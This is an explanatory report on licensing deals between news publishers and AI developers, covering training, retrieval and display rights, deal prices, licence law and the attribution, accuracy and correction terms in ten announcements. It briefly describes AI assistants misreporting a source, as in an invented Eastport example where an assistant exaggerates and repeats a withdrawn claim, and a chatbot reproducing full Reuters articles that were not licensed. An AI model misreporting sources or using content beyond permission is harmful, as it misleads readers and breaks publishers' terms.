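# Licensing deals between news publishers and AI companies: what they require, who can enforce them, and how they compare with regulation

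## What do publishers sell to AI companies, and when does a contract govern?

A news licensing deal is a contract in which a publisher lets an AI developer (a company that builds or runs AI models and assistants) use its journalism, usually for money. The Associated Press signed an early deal in July 2023, licensing part of its archive to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that AI companies had signed about 280 licensing deals with copyright owners, including news publishers, by April 2026. Other publishers sued instead, and some did both. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and later licensed its work to Amazon.

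Most of the contracts are secret. Simon (2024), in *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers*, notes that outsiders must rely mostly on press releases and limited reporting in the trade press. The terms matter to readers as well as the signatories, because readers now get news from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, which answer questions in their own words. A contract could require the developer to handle news carefully in those answers, or it could provide only for payment.

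### One article, three uses

The Eastport Courier, an invented local newspaper, reports on Monday that inspectors found lead above the legal limit in the tap water of three of the town's twelve schools, including Hillside School. An AI developer can use that article at several stages.

Training use comes first in a model's life. The developer copies the article into a vast collection of text. Software then has the model predict each passage piece by piece, and adjusts the model's billions of internal parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. Afterwards the model holds only a faint trace of the article, mixed with the traces of everything else, rather than a file labelled "Courier". The parties cannot remove that trace without destroying the model, according to IAB's *AI Intellectual Property and Transactions Digital Advertising Playbook* (2025), a drafting guide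 from the trade body for online advertising.

Training data can also be up to six months old, according to the web consultant Martin Alderson in Digiday's *WTF is AI 'grounding' licensing, and why do publishers say it matters*, so a model that answers a question on Friday will almost certainly lack Monday's story. Retrieval use, also called grounding, supplies the model with current articles. When someone asks about the water in Eastport's schools, the system searches for relevant pages, fetches the Courier's article and gives the model its text along with the question. The system repeats this process for new questions, and Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with online publishers, told Digiday that AI systems sometimes scrape the same piece thousands of times a day.

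Display use is what the user sees of an article, such as a summary, a quotation or a headline, perhaps with a logo and a link. It often follows retrieval, but either can occur without the other. A system can fetch an article to check a figure and show none of it, and a model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data without fetching anything.

Because these uses are distinct, a contract can permit some and not others. According to IAB's guide, publishers may forbid training and still allow retrieval. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists a deal between the book publisher HarperCollins and Microsoft that covers training but limits verbatim output. A spokesperson for Gannett, the owner of USA Today, confirmed to Digiday that the AI search company Perplexity uses Gannett's content in its answers through retrieval. Digiday describes the arrangement as a share of advertising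 revenue, not a training deal. The newsletter article *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* notes that the announcement of the Guardian's deal to appear in ChatGPT doesn't mention training. This is weak evidence that the deal excludes training, since a press release can leave out a term that the contract contains.

The use a publisher sells also limits what it can sensibly ask for in return. Aaron Rubin, a licensing lawyer, told Digiday that retrieval deals depend on whether the content appears in the output, with a citation and a link, whereas training need not reflect any particular article. A publisher that has licensed its content only for training will struggle to connect a given answer with a given story, so it has little basis for seeking promises about answers.

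### Permission, and a promise not to sue

Copyright lets a publisher stop others from copying, distributing or adapting its articles. A licence gives one buyer permission to do so while the publisher keeps ownership. Most reported AI deals are non-exclusive, according to IAB, so the publisher can sell the same permission to other developers. Publishers maintain that putting an article on the open web grants no such permission. Doug Leeds co-founded RSL, a standard for licence terms that software can read. He told the Reuters Institute, in *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options*, that developers cannot treat an article's presence on the web as permission to retrieve it, train on it or substitute for it.

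Lawyers disagree about what a licence gives the buyer, and *The Nature of an Intellectual Property License* (Contreras, 2022) sets out two views. A US appeals court held in a patent case that a licence is in essence a promise by the owner not to sue. The law professor Chris Newman objects that a licence is more like a theatre ticket, which gives the holder permission to be there rather than making them a trespasser the owner has agreed not to sue. The two views usually lead to the same result, but they can differ when a deal collapses. Suppose a developer trains a model under licence in the first year and breaks a major promise in the second, and the publisher ends the contract. If the licence was only a promise not to sue, the publisher could now sue over the first year's copying too, whereas that copying would remain lawful if the licence was permission. Newman's view fits the settled rule,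 which protects acts done while a licence was in force.

The licence is usually part of a longer agreement that contains other promises, and the consequences of breaking one depend on how it is worded. If the permission depends on keeping a promise, that promise is a condition, and a buyer who breaks it infringes copyright and risks a court order to stop. Otherwise it is a covenant, an ordinary contractual promise, and the usual remedy is money. When the text is ambiguous, courts tend to treat the promise as a covenant. In *Graham v. James*, recounted in *Retrospective* on the law blog internetcases, a licensee had failed to credit the licensed work's author. The court vacated the finding of infringement because the author had not shown that the licensee broke a condition of the licence.

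*MDY v. Blizzard*, a dispute over software that played World of Warcraft automatically, added a further hurdle. The court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term concerns something that copyright itself controls. It gave the example of a licence that lets a buyer make one copy of a book but not read the last ten pages. A buyer who reads them breaks the contract but does not infringe copyright, because copyright does not reserve reading to the owner. Misreporting a news article seems similar, since an inaccurate summary copies no more than an accurate one. A publisher could try to license only faithful summaries, but it would still have to show that the unfaithful one copied protected expression. A promise of accuracy is therefore probably enforceable only under contract law.

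### Why pay for a use that may already be lawful?

AI developers argue in US courts that much of their copying is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A company can hold this view and still buy licences.

The familiar reason to buy a licence is legal safety. Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, describes a documentary-maker who films a former factory worker singing two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song. She may have a good fair use defence, but fair use is hard to predict, a court can halt the film before any trial, and the penalties can far exceed the price of a licence, so she pays for one. This habit then affects the law, because judges weighing fair use consider whether a market for licences exists, and each unneeded licence is evidence of one.

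AI developers only partly fit this picture. Gibson expects the effect where the copyist has deep pockets and high upfront costs and where others can easily detect the copying. The leading developers have the money and the costs, but publishers can easily detect copying only when their text is displayed, because they can't see the copies used for training. Fear of lawsuits should therefore make developers more willing to buy display rights than training rights. Some investors have even preferred the legal risk. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a backer of the AI music company Suno who would probably not have invested if the company had started with record-label deals.

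Access is a stronger reason for developers to buy licenses. Fair use excuses copying, but it does not oblige a publisher to open its paywall or supply a live feed, so even a developer certain of winning every lawsuit would need the publisher's cooperation for both. Rogerson of the Financial Times told Digiday that very large companies such as Microsoft are building paid marketplaces for grounding. Rogerson also described a scheme in which an assistant checks that a user already subscribes to a news site and then draws on that site's paid articles. Jurcys and Fenwick also cite more reliable data and a public reputation for ethical practice as motives.

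A developer can have all of this without changing how its assistant treats an article. But besides cash, publishers hope for greater control over how AI products use and present their work, according to Simon.

### Attribution, accuracy and correction

That control could take the form of three separate promises.

- Attribution means naming the publisher as the source of a statement, with or without a link.
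- An accuracy duty is a promise that the assistant's answer will report the source article faithfully.
- A correction duty is a promise to stop repeating a claim once the publisher has corrected or withdrawn it, or to fix a wrong answer on notice.

In the Eastport example, the Courier publishes a correction on Wednesday saying that the laboratory had mixed up two samples and Hillside's water is fine. On Friday a parent asks an AI assistant whether the town's school water is safe. The assistant replies that, according to the Eastport Courier, inspectors found illegal levels of lead in most of the town's schools, including Hillside, and it adds a link.

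The answer's attribution is correct, but the answer breaks the accuracy duty by saying "most", since the Courier never reported more than three schools out of twelve. It also breaks the correction duty by naming Hillside two days after the paper withdrew its claim about that school.

The accuracy duty requires an answer to match the article, even if the article is wrong. If the assistant had said on Tuesday that the Courier reported high lead in three schools, including Hillside, it would have met this duty despite being wrong about the water. Saying the same thing on Friday would break the correction duty. An assistant that named the correct two schools without mentioning the Courier would serve the parent well but deny the paper its credit.

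Attribution without accuracy and correction can leave a publisher worse off than no attribution, because errors then carry the publisher's name. IAB warns of this and advises publishers who expect prominent credit to investigate the AI product first and to negotiate a way out. Its guide lists nine matters for a content licence to settle, including attribution but not accuracy or correction.

### When a contract governs

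Lawyers call the making of rules by contract "private ordering". Braucher, in *New Frontiers in Private Ordering*, describes contract law as a way for the state to support private arrangements by providing remedies for some broken promises. Licences and terms of service already govern many scholarly uses of copyrighted works, as Hansen, Xu and Samberg (2025) observe, and sometimes purport to override rights that Congress gave to users.

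Some contracts plainly regulate. *The New Wal-Mart Effect*, a law review article that treats supply contracts as part of global environmental governance, reports that most of the biggest companies in eight retail and industrial sectors hold their suppliers to environmental standards. A factory that wants the order has to pollute less, and its neighbours benefit without signing anything. The scholar Julia Black, quoted in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), defines regulation broadly enough to include these contracts, as a sustained attempt to change others' behaviour towards some identified end, usually through rules and some means of enforcing them, "legal or non-legal".

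Applied to news licences, that idea yields four conditions. A deal governs when:

1. it requires conduct beyond payment;
2. someone can check compliance;
3. someone can enforce it;
4. it affects people outside the deal.

A contract that requires only payment leaves a developer free to run its assistant exactly as before. If the Courier sells its archive for a flat fee, Friday's answer stays the same. Usage fees are a borderline case, since a developer that pays per retrieval has a reason to retrieve less, but the fee does not govern how it treats the articles it does fetch. A ban on training is also borderline, because it restricts the developer's copying but has no bearing on whether an answer is faithful.

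An AI company risks little by breaking a promise that nobody can check. Each of an assistant's answers appears on one person's screen, and the wording changes each time someone asks, so the Courier would never see most of the answers that carry its name. *Aegon* (2026), a proposal for verifiable access records, starts from the premise that no audit trail exists to prove that an AI system accessed content legally. Access is still easier to check than use, because a log can show that the system fetched the article on Friday without showing how the system used it in an answer. IAB calls record-keeping and audit rights critical for revenue-sharing deals, but their purpose there is to count money, not to check answers.

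*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) urges policymakers to take promises of private enforcement "with a grain of salt" and to regulate misuse by statute. It addresses the standard terms that developers attach to their models. One of its main doubts is whether users ever entered a valid contract, which is hardly a concern when two companies have negotiated and signed a deal. A publisher that supplies live articles can also respond to a breach without going to court, by cutting off the supply. A publisher that sold a single training use can't do this because it has already handed over the material. The parent in Eastport signed no contract, and so can neither enforce one nor cut off a supply.

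A contract that governs, unlike an ordinary business contract, affects outsiders. Contracts "generally affect only their parties", a US appeals court wrote in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*. If a developer promises the Courier a monthly traffic report, the promise may be demanding, easy to check and enforceable, but it makes no difference to anyone who asks about the water, as a faithful answer would. Effects on outsiders can also be harmful. *Privatizing Copyright* quotes the *ProCD* line to dispute it, and describes confidential agreements between large copyright owners and platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. Those agreements determine what millions of people may post, remove the protection of fair use, and bind users who are not allowed to read them. Openness is not one of the four conditions, because a secret contract can still govern, though secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find out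 when it governs badly.

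## Which deals exist, and what is paid for?

Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, keeps a list of deals between AI developers and owners of all kinds of content. The list had 91 deals in June 2026, when he published the figures in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). News accounted for 48 of them. OpenAI had signed 24, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. By September the list had reached 99, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

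Kelly counts only deals that somebody has announced or reported. His total is about a third of the 280 that Jurcys and Fenwick give, so they must be counting differently. A former dealmaker at Meta told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. That is one person's guess, but even at a tenth of that ratio, the public deals would be a small sample. They are probably also unrepresentative, since companies choose which deals to announce.

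Announcements seldom include a price, and many of the best-known figures come from the Wall Street Journal. One of its articles, republished by To Vima, gave sums for Amazon's contract with the New York Times and for OpenAI's contracts with News Corp and Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports the price of a deal between News Corp and Meta, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* lists the price of a deal with Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher now called People Inc.

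| Contract | Price | Average per year | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Axel Springer (2023) | At least $25–30 million over three years | About $8–10 million | Press report |
| OpenAI and News Corp (2024) | Possibly over $250 million in five years | About $50 million | Press report, unnamed sources |
| OpenAI and Dotdash Meredith (2024) | At least $16 million a year | $16 million | Estimate from the parent company's statements to investors |
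| Amazon and the New York Times (2025) | $20–25 million a year | $20–25 million | Press report, unnamed sources |
| Meta and News Corp (2026) | Up to $50 million a year | Up to $50 million | Press report |

### Fixed fees

The Associated Press (AP) had no such figures when it signed its first contract with OpenAI in July 2023. The two-year contract let OpenAI train on AP stories for an undisclosed fee, according to MediaPost. It also reportedly let AP revise the terms if another publisher struck a better deal, according to PYMNTS's *AP's Licensing Deal With OpenAI Includes First-Mover Safeguard*.

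News Corp's contract with OpenAI, ten months later, covered more. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) announced permission to access current and archived articles from News Corp's main newspapers, display them in answers and use them to improve OpenAI's products. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, put the contract's value at over $250 million. *The Economics of AI Training Data* reports that this value includes substantial credits for OpenAI's services as well as cash. The cash is therefore lower than the headline figure, by an amount that neither company has published.

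The same paper describes the contract as exclusive and suggests that News Corp earned a premium for exclusivity. If so, the exclusivity was narrow or short, because News Corp has since sold its content to Meta. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, has named both companies as partners, which confirms the Meta deal. Its price is less certain, because "up to" $50 million is a maximum and nobody has explained what would make Meta pay less.

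Amazon pays the New York Times in cash, according to the Journal's sources. In return, Amazon can train its models on articles from the Times, its cooking service and its sports site The Athletic, and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as the Alexa assistant. The Journal calls this the Times's first AI-related licence. Kelly's list begins with an earlier $100 million arrangement between the Times and Google, so when the market began depends on what counts as an AI deal.

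A fixed fee gives the publisher no financial stake in how often an assistant uses its work. The Eastport Courier would earn the same fee whether assistants fetched its story about the schools' water once or a million times.

### Fees that depend on use

Dotdash Meredith's contract with OpenAI combines a fixed payment, which OpenAI owes however little it uses the articles, with a variable payment that rises with use. The $16 million figure is an estimate, reached by multiplying one quarter's growth in licensing income by four and rounding to about that amount. The publisher's parent company, IAC, reported that growth to investors and credited most of it to OpenAI.

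The variable part may be modest. In November 2025 the publisher's chief executive, Neil Vogel, described the OpenAI contract as an "all you can eat" lump sum, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. He contrasted it with the "a la carte" marketplace that Microsoft was building, where buyers pay for each use. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was to be the first buyer. USA Today Co. and AP joined the marketplace around the same time. Kristin Heitmann, AP's chief revenue officer, called the project "very early days and experimental" and said that AP wanted to be involved so that it could object when it needed to.

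Amazon has used both fixed and usage-based payments. It pays the Times a set sum each year, but in 2026 it signed a usage-based deal with Reach, the publisher of the Mirror and the Express, for its Nova model and Alexa. Bargaining power may explain the difference, since a guaranteed fee puts the risk of low use on the buyer, and the Times could insist on one more easily than Reach could.

Some developers share revenue instead. ProRata, a start-up that runs the AI search engine Gist.ai, promises publishers half of what it earns and says it has signed up more than 500 of them. As far as Kelly knows, ProRata has not yet paid them. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first buyer of a collective licence that also pays publishers according to use (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

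### How much the fees matter to publishers

Amazon's $20–25 million a year is between 0.8% and 1% of the New York Times's 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion. The $16 million for Dotdash Meredith is 0.9% of its 2024 revenue of about $1.8 billion.

News Corp falls in the same range, but only with two contracts combined. It reported revenue of $2.28 billion for the quarter to September 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). If Meta pays its maximum and OpenAI's payments are spread evenly, the two contracts bring in about $25 million a quarter, or 1.1% of revenue.

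These percentages understate the deals' importance because nearly all of the fee is profit. The articles already exist, and sending them to another customer costs little. Kelly calls the money "gravy" and argues that OpenAI's $50 million a year could exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn. The $25 million is about 12% of News Corp's $215 million net income for that quarter. The true share would be lower, because the fees are taxable and some of the OpenAI money comes as credits.

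A publisher could survive losing a contract of this size, but its managers would have to explain the drop in profit. That probably makes them more reluctant to threaten a paying customer over a bad answer.

The Times also has legal bills to set against Amazon's fee, which comes to between $5 million and $6.3 million a quarter. It reported $4 million in AI litigation costs in the results it published in early November 2026.

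### From training to retrieval and display

According to Kelly, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. In September 2026 he said that roughly 40 to 50% of deals emphasised training. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the share of deals that include training has probably fallen less than these figures suggest.

His count of deals for live access or attribution is easier to interpret. He recorded 2 such deals out of 12 in 2023 and 11 out of 28 in 2024. In June, he projected 34 out of 36 for 2026. These figures include music, images and other content as well as news.

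Individual news deals mostly follow the same pattern. In April 2025 the Washington Post agreed to let ChatGPT display summaries, quotations and links when answering relevant questions. Digiday noted that the announcement did not mention training, though the contract may still allow it, as may the Guardian's. Five weeks later the Times and Amazon announced a contract that expressly allows training.

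Other publishers license training, retrieval and display together. Jon Roberts of People Inc. said in Digiday's *People Inc.'s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom* that the company's flat-fee contracts involve "some amount of training", but he stressed that a direct feed is faster and more useful to the buyer than crawling the publisher's website. Many contracts have therefore added retrieval and display to training.

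News agencies signed deals early because they have always sold a constant supply of fresh stories. In January 2025 AP agreed to supply Google's Gemini with real-time news. The same week Agence France-Presse gave the French company Mistral access to its daily output of 2,300 stories in six languages, for use in the assistant Le Chat. Newspapers followed. According to AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026), a July 2026 deal for an undisclosed sum lets Copilot show headlines, snippets and summaries from Nine's Australian papers, including the Sydney Morning Herald, and Copilot directs users to the papers for the full story. Nine had already sold content to two Australian corporations for their private AI systems, so AI developers are no longer the only buyers.

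Developers depend on publishers for current articles, and publishers have learned to withhold them. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company whose network carries about a fifth of all websites, launched tools that block AI crawlers. Kelly, in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Deals Hit New High*, argues that these tools contributed to the surge in deals late that year because many developers would rather pay than lose access. He also cites Microsoft's desire to depend less on OpenAI and Meta's effort to catch up with its rivals.

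A publisher that sells display rights may also worry that readers will get its newest stories from the assistant. News Corp reportedly asked for a delay before its articles appeared in ChatGPT. When Kelly tested this for *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, he found no sign of a delay. Without the contract, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI never agreed to the request or agreed and did not comply.

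### Thomson Reuters sells the archive

Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, has gone against the trend. Its chief executive, Steve Hasker, told a conference in London that it had signed "a select number" of licensing deals covering only its text archive. The deals exclude the live news feed, images, video and audio. The company seeks the highest price and keeps the terms short so that developers must soon negotiate again. Playwire's *Reuters' AI Licensing Strategy* (2026) relays Hasker's remarks and adds that Reuters has separate arrangements for some AI search products, such as Copilot, so the archive-only limit does not apply to everything it sells to AI companies.

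The strategy protects news in its first hours, which is what Reuters' media customers pay for most urgently. Short terms also make up for some of the leverage a publisher loses by handing over training material, because the next negotiation comes sooner, while developers of rival models still need the material.

Leaving the live feed out of a contract does not stop chatbots from reproducing it. Hasker said he searched an unnamed company's chatbot for news of a Russian missile strike on Ukraine and got what was in effect the full Reuters article. An executive at the company called it a "one-off", but Hasker then searched for news about India and Pakistan and got the same result. "I can't look anyone in the eye and tell you we've nailed it," he said of the strategy.

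### Google pays, but avoids the word "licence"

Google's payments are harder to classify. Google executives Stein and Zaidi (2025) wrote in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that the company pays for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs", which are automatic feeds. They announced a pilot programme with Der Spiegel, the Guardian, the Washington Post and others to test AI-written overviews of articles on the publishers' Google News pages, along with audio briefings. Tobitt observes that Google describes these deals as building on its existing commercial partnerships with publishers, most of which fall under the older Google News Showcase scheme, and does not mention licensing.

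More than 400 publications, including CNN, Axios and the Financial Times, had joined Google's AI news program by October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026). Google pays publishers an undisclosed sum for "enhanced content rights". It is unclear which Google products will use CNN's journalism (Sicurella, *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*, 2026).

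The agreements are licences in substance, and the press has generally called them that. Google may have a legal reason for avoiding the word, though this is an inference from its public position. According to Digiday, Roxanne Carter, Google's head of public policy for copyright, told the UK parliament that the company does not believe it needs to license articles outside paywalls for training. Paying for training would give publishers the evidence of a licensing market that Gibson describes, while paying for "display rights" and feeds gives them less of that evidence.

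Google may be acquiring training rights anyway. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* summarises a June 2026 report in The Information, Gehan's *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing*. According to an unnamed source in that report, Google was asking publishers in the pilot for broad rights over their content, including for training, and those that refused would lose fees. If the source is right, publishers are selling training rights through a programme that Google publicly presents as a way to bring them readers.

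### Anthropic buys election data

Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, held out longest among the large American developers that publishers sought deals with. Media executives said in August 2026 that Anthropic considered its use of their content fair use and had no plans to buy licences. On November 4, the trade magazine Adweek reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had signed a deal with AP. Adweek described it as Anthropic's first payment to a digital news publisher. Neither company has disclosed the deal's price or length.

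Accounts of the Adweek article differ on what Anthropic bought. Ehsan describes "polling data" credited to AP and cautions that the report does not mention election results. The Chinese portal 凤凰网's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026) describes live election results, also credited to AP. Results seem more likely because AP counts votes in national, state and local elections across the US. It also signed a separate contract with OpenAI in 2026 that uses the same vote-counting system and runs through the 2028 elections.

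The AP deal doesn't show that Anthropic has changed its mind about fair use. US copyright does not protect facts such as vote totals, so if Anthropic bought election results, it needed AP's speed and accuracy more than its legal permission. Claude was also short of current news because publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers.

### Credits, software and newsrooms

Many deals include non-cash benefits whose value is hard to establish. A credit for OpenAI's services is worth its face value only to a publisher that would otherwise have bought those services, and it costs OpenAI less than face value to provide. *The Economics of AI Training Data* adds that credits create lock-in, because leaving becomes expensive once a publisher has built OpenAI's models into its own systems. Dotdash Meredith, for example, runs its advertising tool D/Cipher on OpenAI's technology. A publisher in that position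 would have more to lose from a dispute than its annual fee.

The software is cheap compared with the largest fees. OpenAI reported that 1,400 people at the Financial Times use the business version of ChatGPT every week. If the newspaper received those accounts free and would otherwise have paid $50 a month for each, it would save $840,000 a year.

In January 2025, Axios negotiated a three-year deal that included OpenAI funding for four new local newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Digiday reports that it was the first time OpenAI had funded a newsroom in this way. People in those cities may get more local reporting as a result, regardless of how ChatGPT handles news.

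### Do journalists get a share?

Most journalists have no contractual share in this income. *The Economics of AI Training Data* examined 24 major data deals across several kinds of content and found that only 7 pay the people who created the material. News Corp's journalists are among those who get nothing directly, but authors at HarperCollins, which News Corp owns, receive half of the $5,000 from an AI licence for each title. This is largely because authors usually keep the copyright in their books, while under US law an employer normally owns what its staff write.

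Le Monde is the main exception in news. Journalists at the French newspaper receive 25% of its AI licensing revenue, a share their unions won. A 2019 European directive helps by giving press publishers their own right over online uses of their work. An interviewee in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* says journalists are entitled to part of what publishers earn from deals negotiated under that right. At Le Monde's rate, the staff of the New York Times would share $5 million to $6.3 million a year from Amazon.

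## What do the known terms say about attribution, accuracy and correction?

Most of the contracts are secret, so the main public evidence of how an AI assistant must treat a publisher's articles is the deal announcements, which publishers and AI developers write to present the deals favorably. Vox Media's deal with OpenAI is better documented than most because Vox Media's president described the contract's requirements in a memo to staff.

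The publishers first released several of the announcements on OpenAI's website. By reproducing them, OpenAI has at least accepted their description of its obligations.

### Duties, permissions and aims

A press release can describe a duty, a permission or an aim, and the verb often shows which. The Atlantic's deal contains a duty. According to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), queries that surface the magazine "will include attribution and a link to read the full article". OpenAI would break this promise if ChatGPT summarised an Atlantic article without naming the magazine.

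According to the News Corp announcement a week earlier, OpenAI "has permission to display" articles from News Corp's papers in response to users' questions. This wording doesn't oblige OpenAI to show the articles, or to name the source, such as the Wall Street Journal, when it does. The announcement doesn't mention attribution or links.

Under its May 2026 deal with the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo and the portal UOL, OpenAI "aims to" present news in ChatGPT with an emphasis on naming the publishers and linking to their articles (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could fall short of this aim without breaking a promise.

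News Corp "will share journalistic expertise" with OpenAI "to help ensure the highest journalism standards are present across OpenAI's offering". Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, said the agreement would set "new standards for veracity", but OpenAI does not undertake to follow News Corp's advice. If News Corp's editors complained that ChatGPT kept exaggerating their stories and OpenAI changed nothing, both companies would still have done everything the announcement describes.

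The advice may still help, since an editor who already works with OpenAI can probably report a bad answer faster than a stranger can. A year into the deal, Thomson said the people behind ChatGPT "fully appreciate their responsibilities to our company", according to TheWrap's *New York Times Strikes AI Licensing Deal With Amazon*. His comment suggests a good working relationship, but it doesn't show that the advice has changed any answers.

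### Ten deals compared

The table below sorts the wording of ten deals on attribution, accuracy and correction. "Promised" means the text commits one of the companies to the item. "Mentioned" means the item appears as an aim, a value or a loose description. In the accuracy column, "mentioned" includes deals whose text presents reliable information for users as a purpose or benefit of the deal. The AP row relies on the announcement that America's Newspapers reproduced, the Amazon row on press reports of the New York Times's statement, and the Vox Media row on both the announcement and the memo.

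| Deal | Source named | Link | Accuracy | Correction or removal | Editorial advice | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and AP (2023) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI and Axel Springer (2023) | Promised | Promised | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI and the Financial Times (2024) | Promised | Promised | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
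| OpenAI and News Corp (2024) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Promised | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI and The Atlantic (2024) | Promised | Promised | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Promised | Mentioned |
| OpenAI and Vox Media (2024) | Promised | Promised | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI and the Guardian (2025) | Promised | Promised | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
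| OpenAI and the Washington Post (2025) | Promised | Promised | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
| Amazon and the New York Times (2025) | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI and Folha/UOL (2026) | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Some cells in the table are judgement calls. For example, The Washington Post announced that ChatGPT "will highlight" its journalism, which could mean a prominent position or could just be promotional wording. But under any plausible scoring, the accuracy column would contain no promises and the correction column would be empty.

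The arrangements in the advice column differ in how much influence they suggest. The Atlantic "will help to shape how news is surfaced and presented" in future OpenAI products. This goes further than News Corp's offer because it implies that OpenAI will take account of The Atlantic's views. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, described this more modestly as having "a voice". In OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024), John Ridding, the Financial Times' chief executive, said the company valued being "inside the development loop". None of the three publishers claimed a right to veto anything.

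### Credit and links

Six of the ten deals promise both to name the publisher and to link to it. The Washington Post's deal has the firmest wording. ChatGPT will show the paper's work "always with clear attribution and direct links to full articles", according to the announcement that OpenAI (2025) reproduced. OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023) promises the same two things without the "always". The Financial Times expected users to see "select attributed summaries, quotes and rich links", so somebody chooses which articles appear. TIME's deal also includes a citation and a link back to its site, according to OpenAI's announcement.

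AP's first contract is the clearest exception because it left OpenAI little to attribute. AP licensed part of its text archive, and the announcement describes no display of its stories in answers.

These promises apply only when an answer visibly uses a publisher's work. OpenAI will cite The Atlantic and Vox Media when an answer refers to their work, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). The Vox Media memo, which VentureBeat (2024) published in full, similarly requires links when ChatGPT "displays or references" the company's journalism. Suppose ChatGPT fetched the Eastport Courier's article to check how many schools had lead in their water, then answered in its own words without mentioning the paper. On the ordinary meaning of "references", wording like this would not require ChatGPT to credit the Courier.

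Under the collective licence that Yahoo joined in November 2026, payments depend partly on whether the AI product credits the publisher, and an article used only to check a fact may earn less, Deck reports. That gives Yahoo a reason to name fewer sources if its own bill rises with each credit, but naming a source costs it nothing if it pays a fixed sum for publishers to divide.

A link gives readers some protection against errors because they can check the answer against the original article. The parent in Eastport who followed the link on Friday would have found the Courier's correction if the paper had added it to the original page. Links are the closest thing in the announcements to a way of correcting an answer, and they help only readers who doubt the answer enough to check it.

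Amazon's deal with the Times offers less. The Times's statement mentions "direct links to Times products", which need not be links to the article behind a given answer. An Alexa speaker without a screen can't show links, so naming the newspaper aloud would matter more, but press accounts of the deal do not mention spoken attribution.

Publishers also differ on how much of an article an assistant should reveal. Pam Wasserstein, Vox Media's president, told staff that the contract limits the summary that ChatGPT can display. OpenAI (2025) announced that the Guardian's deal offers users "extended summaries" with attribution and links. A short summary gives readers more reason to visit the publisher's site, but shortening a summary doesn't make it more accurate. A tight enough limit could remove the detail that makes a statement true, for example by reducing "three of the town's twelve schools"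 to "the town's schools".

OpenAI probably didn't need much persuading to name its sources. Tobitt reports that before the New York Times sued, OpenAI thought the two were close to a partnership on "real-time display with attribution in ChatGPT". Attribution takes a developer little work, since a retrieval system already has a record of which page it fetched, and a familiar newspaper's name makes an answer more credible. A promise of attribution is useful to publishers, but it is weak evidence that they can impose terms a developer dislikes.

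The public wording has not become firmer over time either. The Folha text is the newest of the ten and among the weakest, even though the deal ended Folha's lawsuit against OpenAI. Press coverage can make the wording seem firmer than it is. LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL* reports that ChatGPT "will display summaries" with links to the original sources, but OpenAI described this only as an aim.

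Google's partners describe their deals in terms of rights. CNN is giving Google "expanded rights" to its content as part of a strategy that "ensures the safeguarding of its intellectual property", according to CNN's statement and Sicurella. Reach gave Google "enhanced content rights" and will support experiments with AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*). These phrases concern what Google may do with the journalism, but they don't specify any requirements for attribution, accuracy or correction in AI answers.

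### Accuracy and correction

Half of the ten announcements connect the deal with reliable information, but none promises that the assistant will report an article faithfully. The Washington Post's announcement came closest, with a "shared commitment to making reliable, factual information easier to find and engage with". An assistant can make a reliable article easy to find and still misreport it, as happened in Friday's answer about the Eastport schools.

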